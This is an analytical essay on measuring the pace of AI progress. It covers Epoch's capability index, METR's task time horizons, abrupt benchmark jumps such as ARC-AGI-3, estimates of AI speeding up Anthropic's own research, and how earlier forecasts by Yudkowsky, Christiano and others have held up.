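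ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a*(*θ* − *b*)

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty is right half the time, and each extra point of ability multiplies its odds of a right answer by the same factor. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and sharpnesses that best fit all the known scores. If models A and B took an old test, and B and C took a new one, B's results link the two tests, so we can compare A with C.

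Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and 150 to GPT-5. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is for degrees Celsius, so a score of 167 does not mean a third more ability than a score of 126.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 129 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
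| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The last score comes from Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, while models that don't reason in writing have gained about 6. Starting from o1-mini, one of those first models, and adding 14 points a year gives 164 for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra is only a couple of months ahead of that trend, and the uncertainty in recent scores is about as large as its lead.

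### Whether 2024 was a jump

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. The best score rose from 130 in June 2024 to 142.7 in December. At 6 points a year, that gain would have taken a little over two years. It took six months, so the discontinuity is about a year and a half. But the earlier rate is uncertain. Epoch AI has also estimated it at about 8 points a year, which reduces the discontinuity to about one year. Progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower, at 3 points a year, and using that rate makes the discontinuity nearly four years.

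All of these are far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. However, ten years of progress at 6 points a year would be 60 points, and the index rose by only 41 over the whole period, so no increase in this record could have reached the threshold.

Epoch also compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a finite date. It fitted each to the early data and tested how well the curve predicted the results of models from the next six months. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't clearly show whether progress changed abruptly or sped up gradually.

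The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, unlike in much of their recent training. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

Another Epoch AI analysis dated the change of pace to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. This is only weak evidence against those models being the cause, because a fitted line that can change slope but not jump has to steepen before a sudden rise to reach the top of it.

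Ability made a small jump in 2024 and then grew faster, but inputs changed too. Developers let models write out longer reasoning, and they spent more on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. A company that spends little on this training can increase it tenfold without greatly raising its total costs, but only until it becomes a large part of those costs, so some of the faster growth may be temporary. Software also improved. Epoch AI estimated that the training computation needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. Nobody outside the companies has the spending figures needed to tell whether ability also jumped relative to inputs.

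### The length of task a model can finish

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, introduced a measure of ability based on human working time. A model's 50 percent *time horizon* is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model tries each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

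A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the model works alone. The model's chance of success is about even on average across tasks of that length, but it varies from task to task. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR later lowered its estimates for recent models by up to a fifth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

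The original paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. METR's January table implied 89 days since 2024, and later estimates are around four months. These rates multiply the horizon by about 3, 17 and 8 a year, so forecasts depend heavily on which one is used. The four-month figure agrees with the Epoch index (ECI). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points double the 80 percent horizon. At 14 points a year, a doubling takes a little over four months. But both measures draw heavily on programming, so they could share a bias.

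Errors in the human completion times affect the trend less than the individual horizons. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for such errors in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, although a plausible error could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. If people are slower than METR thinks by the same factor on all tasks, every model's horizon rises by that factor and the slope stays the same. An error that grew with task length would change the slope. METR may have introduced such an error by hiring stronger people for harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test that.

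The same proportional increase in time horizon can require different gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI systems than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models made the easier step between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of the growth in those two years required little improvement in capability. This doesn't explain the growth since then, which has been on harder tasks.

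### Why measurements stop at 16 hours

METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. The tasks were too easy to show where the model starts to fail.

Suppose the odds of success fall by 45 percent each time a task doubles in length, and a tester has ten tasks of about 16 hours. If the model solves six, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is estimated at about 26 hours. If it solves seven, the estimate is 43 hours, and if it solves eight, 80 hours. Solving one more task by luck can therefore nearly double the estimate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier, that range implies a doubling time of anywhere from two to five months, which could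 fit a sharp acceleration or none.

In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

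Naam thinks charts like these badly misrepresent real work. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI, he puts the 80 percent horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Much of this gap is unsurprising, since METR's tasks are tidy and its human times are closer to a new employee's than an expert's. A fixed gap also wouldn't change the growth rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. This claim rests on only a few months of company data, and OpenAI changed its method during that period, but a longer record of the same kind would be better evidence than another benchmark.

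### From almost nothing to most of the marks

The steepest recent rise was on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. People can solve all the games. The scores below come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, and were obtained with its standard software so that they are comparable.

| Model | Score published | ARC-AGI-3 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
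| Claude Opus 4.6 | spring 2026 | 0.5% | 155 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 167 |

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose more steeply than is normal even in the middle of a test's useful life. Under the formula behind Epoch's method, equal gains in ability should multiply the odds of success by the same factor. In the first interval, the index rose by about 6.6 points and the odds on ARC-AGI-3 rose 86-fold. In the second, the index rose by about 5.4 points and the odds rose fourfold. Scores near zero are imprecise, but even if the first score had really been 1 percent, the odds would have risen 43-fold in the first interval.

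Perhaps developers began to train for this kind of game once the test was public. Or the games may need several skills together, so that models scored nothing until they had the last one. The published scores fit either explanation. Scores also depend on how the model keeps track of a game. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, and on the same day it scored 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model has in view.

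The rise in scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, looks just as abrupt but is easier to reconcile with steady progress. The best score was about 5 percent in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports 97.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

Epoch had revised the problems in between, after finding errors in 42 percent of the whole FrontierMath collection. These errors can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5 percent would correspond to only about 9 percent on the rest.

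The index rose by nearly 20 points over those 14 months. If ability grew at a constant rate, a single S-shaped curve through the two scores would have climbed by about 2 percentage points a month at the start and 12 in the middle. Such a curve can be drawn through any two scores, so this shows only that the result doesn't require a jump. Scores from the months in between would be a better test.

In computer security, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that two models were well above its trend. If horizons double every four months, a model with four times the expected horizon is eight months ahead of the trend. That lead could matter a great deal to someone defending a network and still be a small discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure. Two models are also too few to show whether the trend had steepened or had only been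 interrupted.

### How steep curves add up to a steady line

Epoch's formula shows how all this can happen while the overall index rises steadily. Suppose five tests have difficulties of 130, 138, 146, 154 and 162, and each has a sharpness of 0.5.

| Ability | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 134 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
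| 142 | 100% | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 150 | 100% | 100% | 88% | 12% | 0% | 60% |
| 158 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% | 12% | 80% |
| 166 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% | 98% |

At 14 points a year, each row represents about seven months. In that time, the score on one test rises from 12 to 88 percent, while the average rises by about 20 points. Someone who followed only test 4 would see no progress for nearly two years and then a sudden jump.

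As in the earlier example of token budgets, the average rises steadily because the difficulties are evenly spaced. Real tests tend to be spaced this way too, because when models master one, people write another that is slightly too hard for them. The index would therefore hide a jump in a single skill, but not a jump in every skill at once. A model that suddenly gained 20 points would pass two or three of these tests together, and no released model has done that.

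### AI that speeds up AI research

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect AI to accelerate its own development. Anthropic has published some self-reported figures on this. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it said that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. It used its own models to make the ratings.

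AI can do more of the research work without making progress much faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the company had passed two overall.

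METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, growth since October 2025 had been 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

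METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason for the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this figure was uncertain. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

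Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and because the estimate depends on models they can't test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi notes that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace, and that including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

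The public Epoch scores allow a rough check on the whole industry. The best score rose by about 13 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, and by about 18 a year from then to September 2026. That is 40 percent faster, but if GPT-6 Astra's score is 3 points too high, the difference falls to under 20 percent. A doubling at one company could easily go unnoticed in these scores.

Anthropic staff who used its best internal model reported a much larger effect, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier staff survey, METR (2026) had criticised the sample size and the wording of the questions. The two figures could still be compatible. If AI makes 55 percent of the work 12 times faster and doesn't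 speed up the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, the whole job goes only about twice as fast.

### Whether the loop can keep itself going

One doubling of research speed is not enough to show whether another will follow. We would also need to know whether Yudkowsky's *k* is above 1 and how long each round takes. What METR found fits each of three cases, which differ in how much progress later doublings take. In the first, each takes as much progress as Anthropic made in the past year, which would have taken two years at the old rate. At double speed, the next doubling would arrive in one year, and the following two after a further six months, then three. If each doubling instead takes twice as much progress as the last, starting with the next one, they arrive every two years. If each takes three times as much, the gaps grow from three years to four and a half, then nearly seven.

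METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of research.

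The November tests suggest that choosing what to study might be a bottleneck. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR was also told at Anthropic that the gains came mainly from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone, though there were some signs that this would soon change. If people still have to choose what to study, the share of the work that AI can't speed up will limit the overall speedup, as in the calculation with 55 percent.

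### How the predictions have fared

Yudkowsky expected modest changes in design to bring large gains. Reasoning models are a fair example of a change in training that improved many abilities within months, and the rise on ARC-AGI-3 supports his warning that particular abilities will surprise people even when the general trend is smooth. But the overall gain of 2024 was far smaller than the leap he infers from human evolution, and no company has moved far ahead of the others. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about four and a half months behind the best public model on the Epoch index. Unreleased models could be further ahead, so this is evidence only against a runaway lead among public models.

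Soares predicted that at some point abilities would spread suddenly to fields far from a system's training. So far the fastest gains have come in mathematics and programming, which developers train for directly. He didn't say how capable a system would have to be before this spread happened, so his prediction could still be correct.

Christiano's claim that mediocre versions come before great ones has held up well. AI assisted researchers before it led any projects, and its effect on the pace of research was modest before it was large. Neither the four-year doubling of world output that he predicted nor the one-year doubling he expected to follow it has happened. He also imagined research doubling in speed and then doubling again six months later, which can now be checked. If METR's estimate for October 2026 marks the first doubling at Anthropic, the second would be due around April 2027,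 although he was describing the whole field.

Revenue also fits his view. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from adding together companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold each year, and another starts with 10 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

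*Limits to Learning* used the cultural explanation to predict that AI would advance fastest where a computer can set problems and check the answers. The results match this closely, with progress speeding up in mathematics and programming and lagging in judgment. But anyone who knows how reinforcement learning works would expect the same pattern, and so would Christiano, because companies improve what they can measure and sell. Pope predicted that progress would speed up sharply once AI contributed more to research than people do. By Anthropic's own count, its models led about a quarter of the work in August, so his prediction can't be tested yet.
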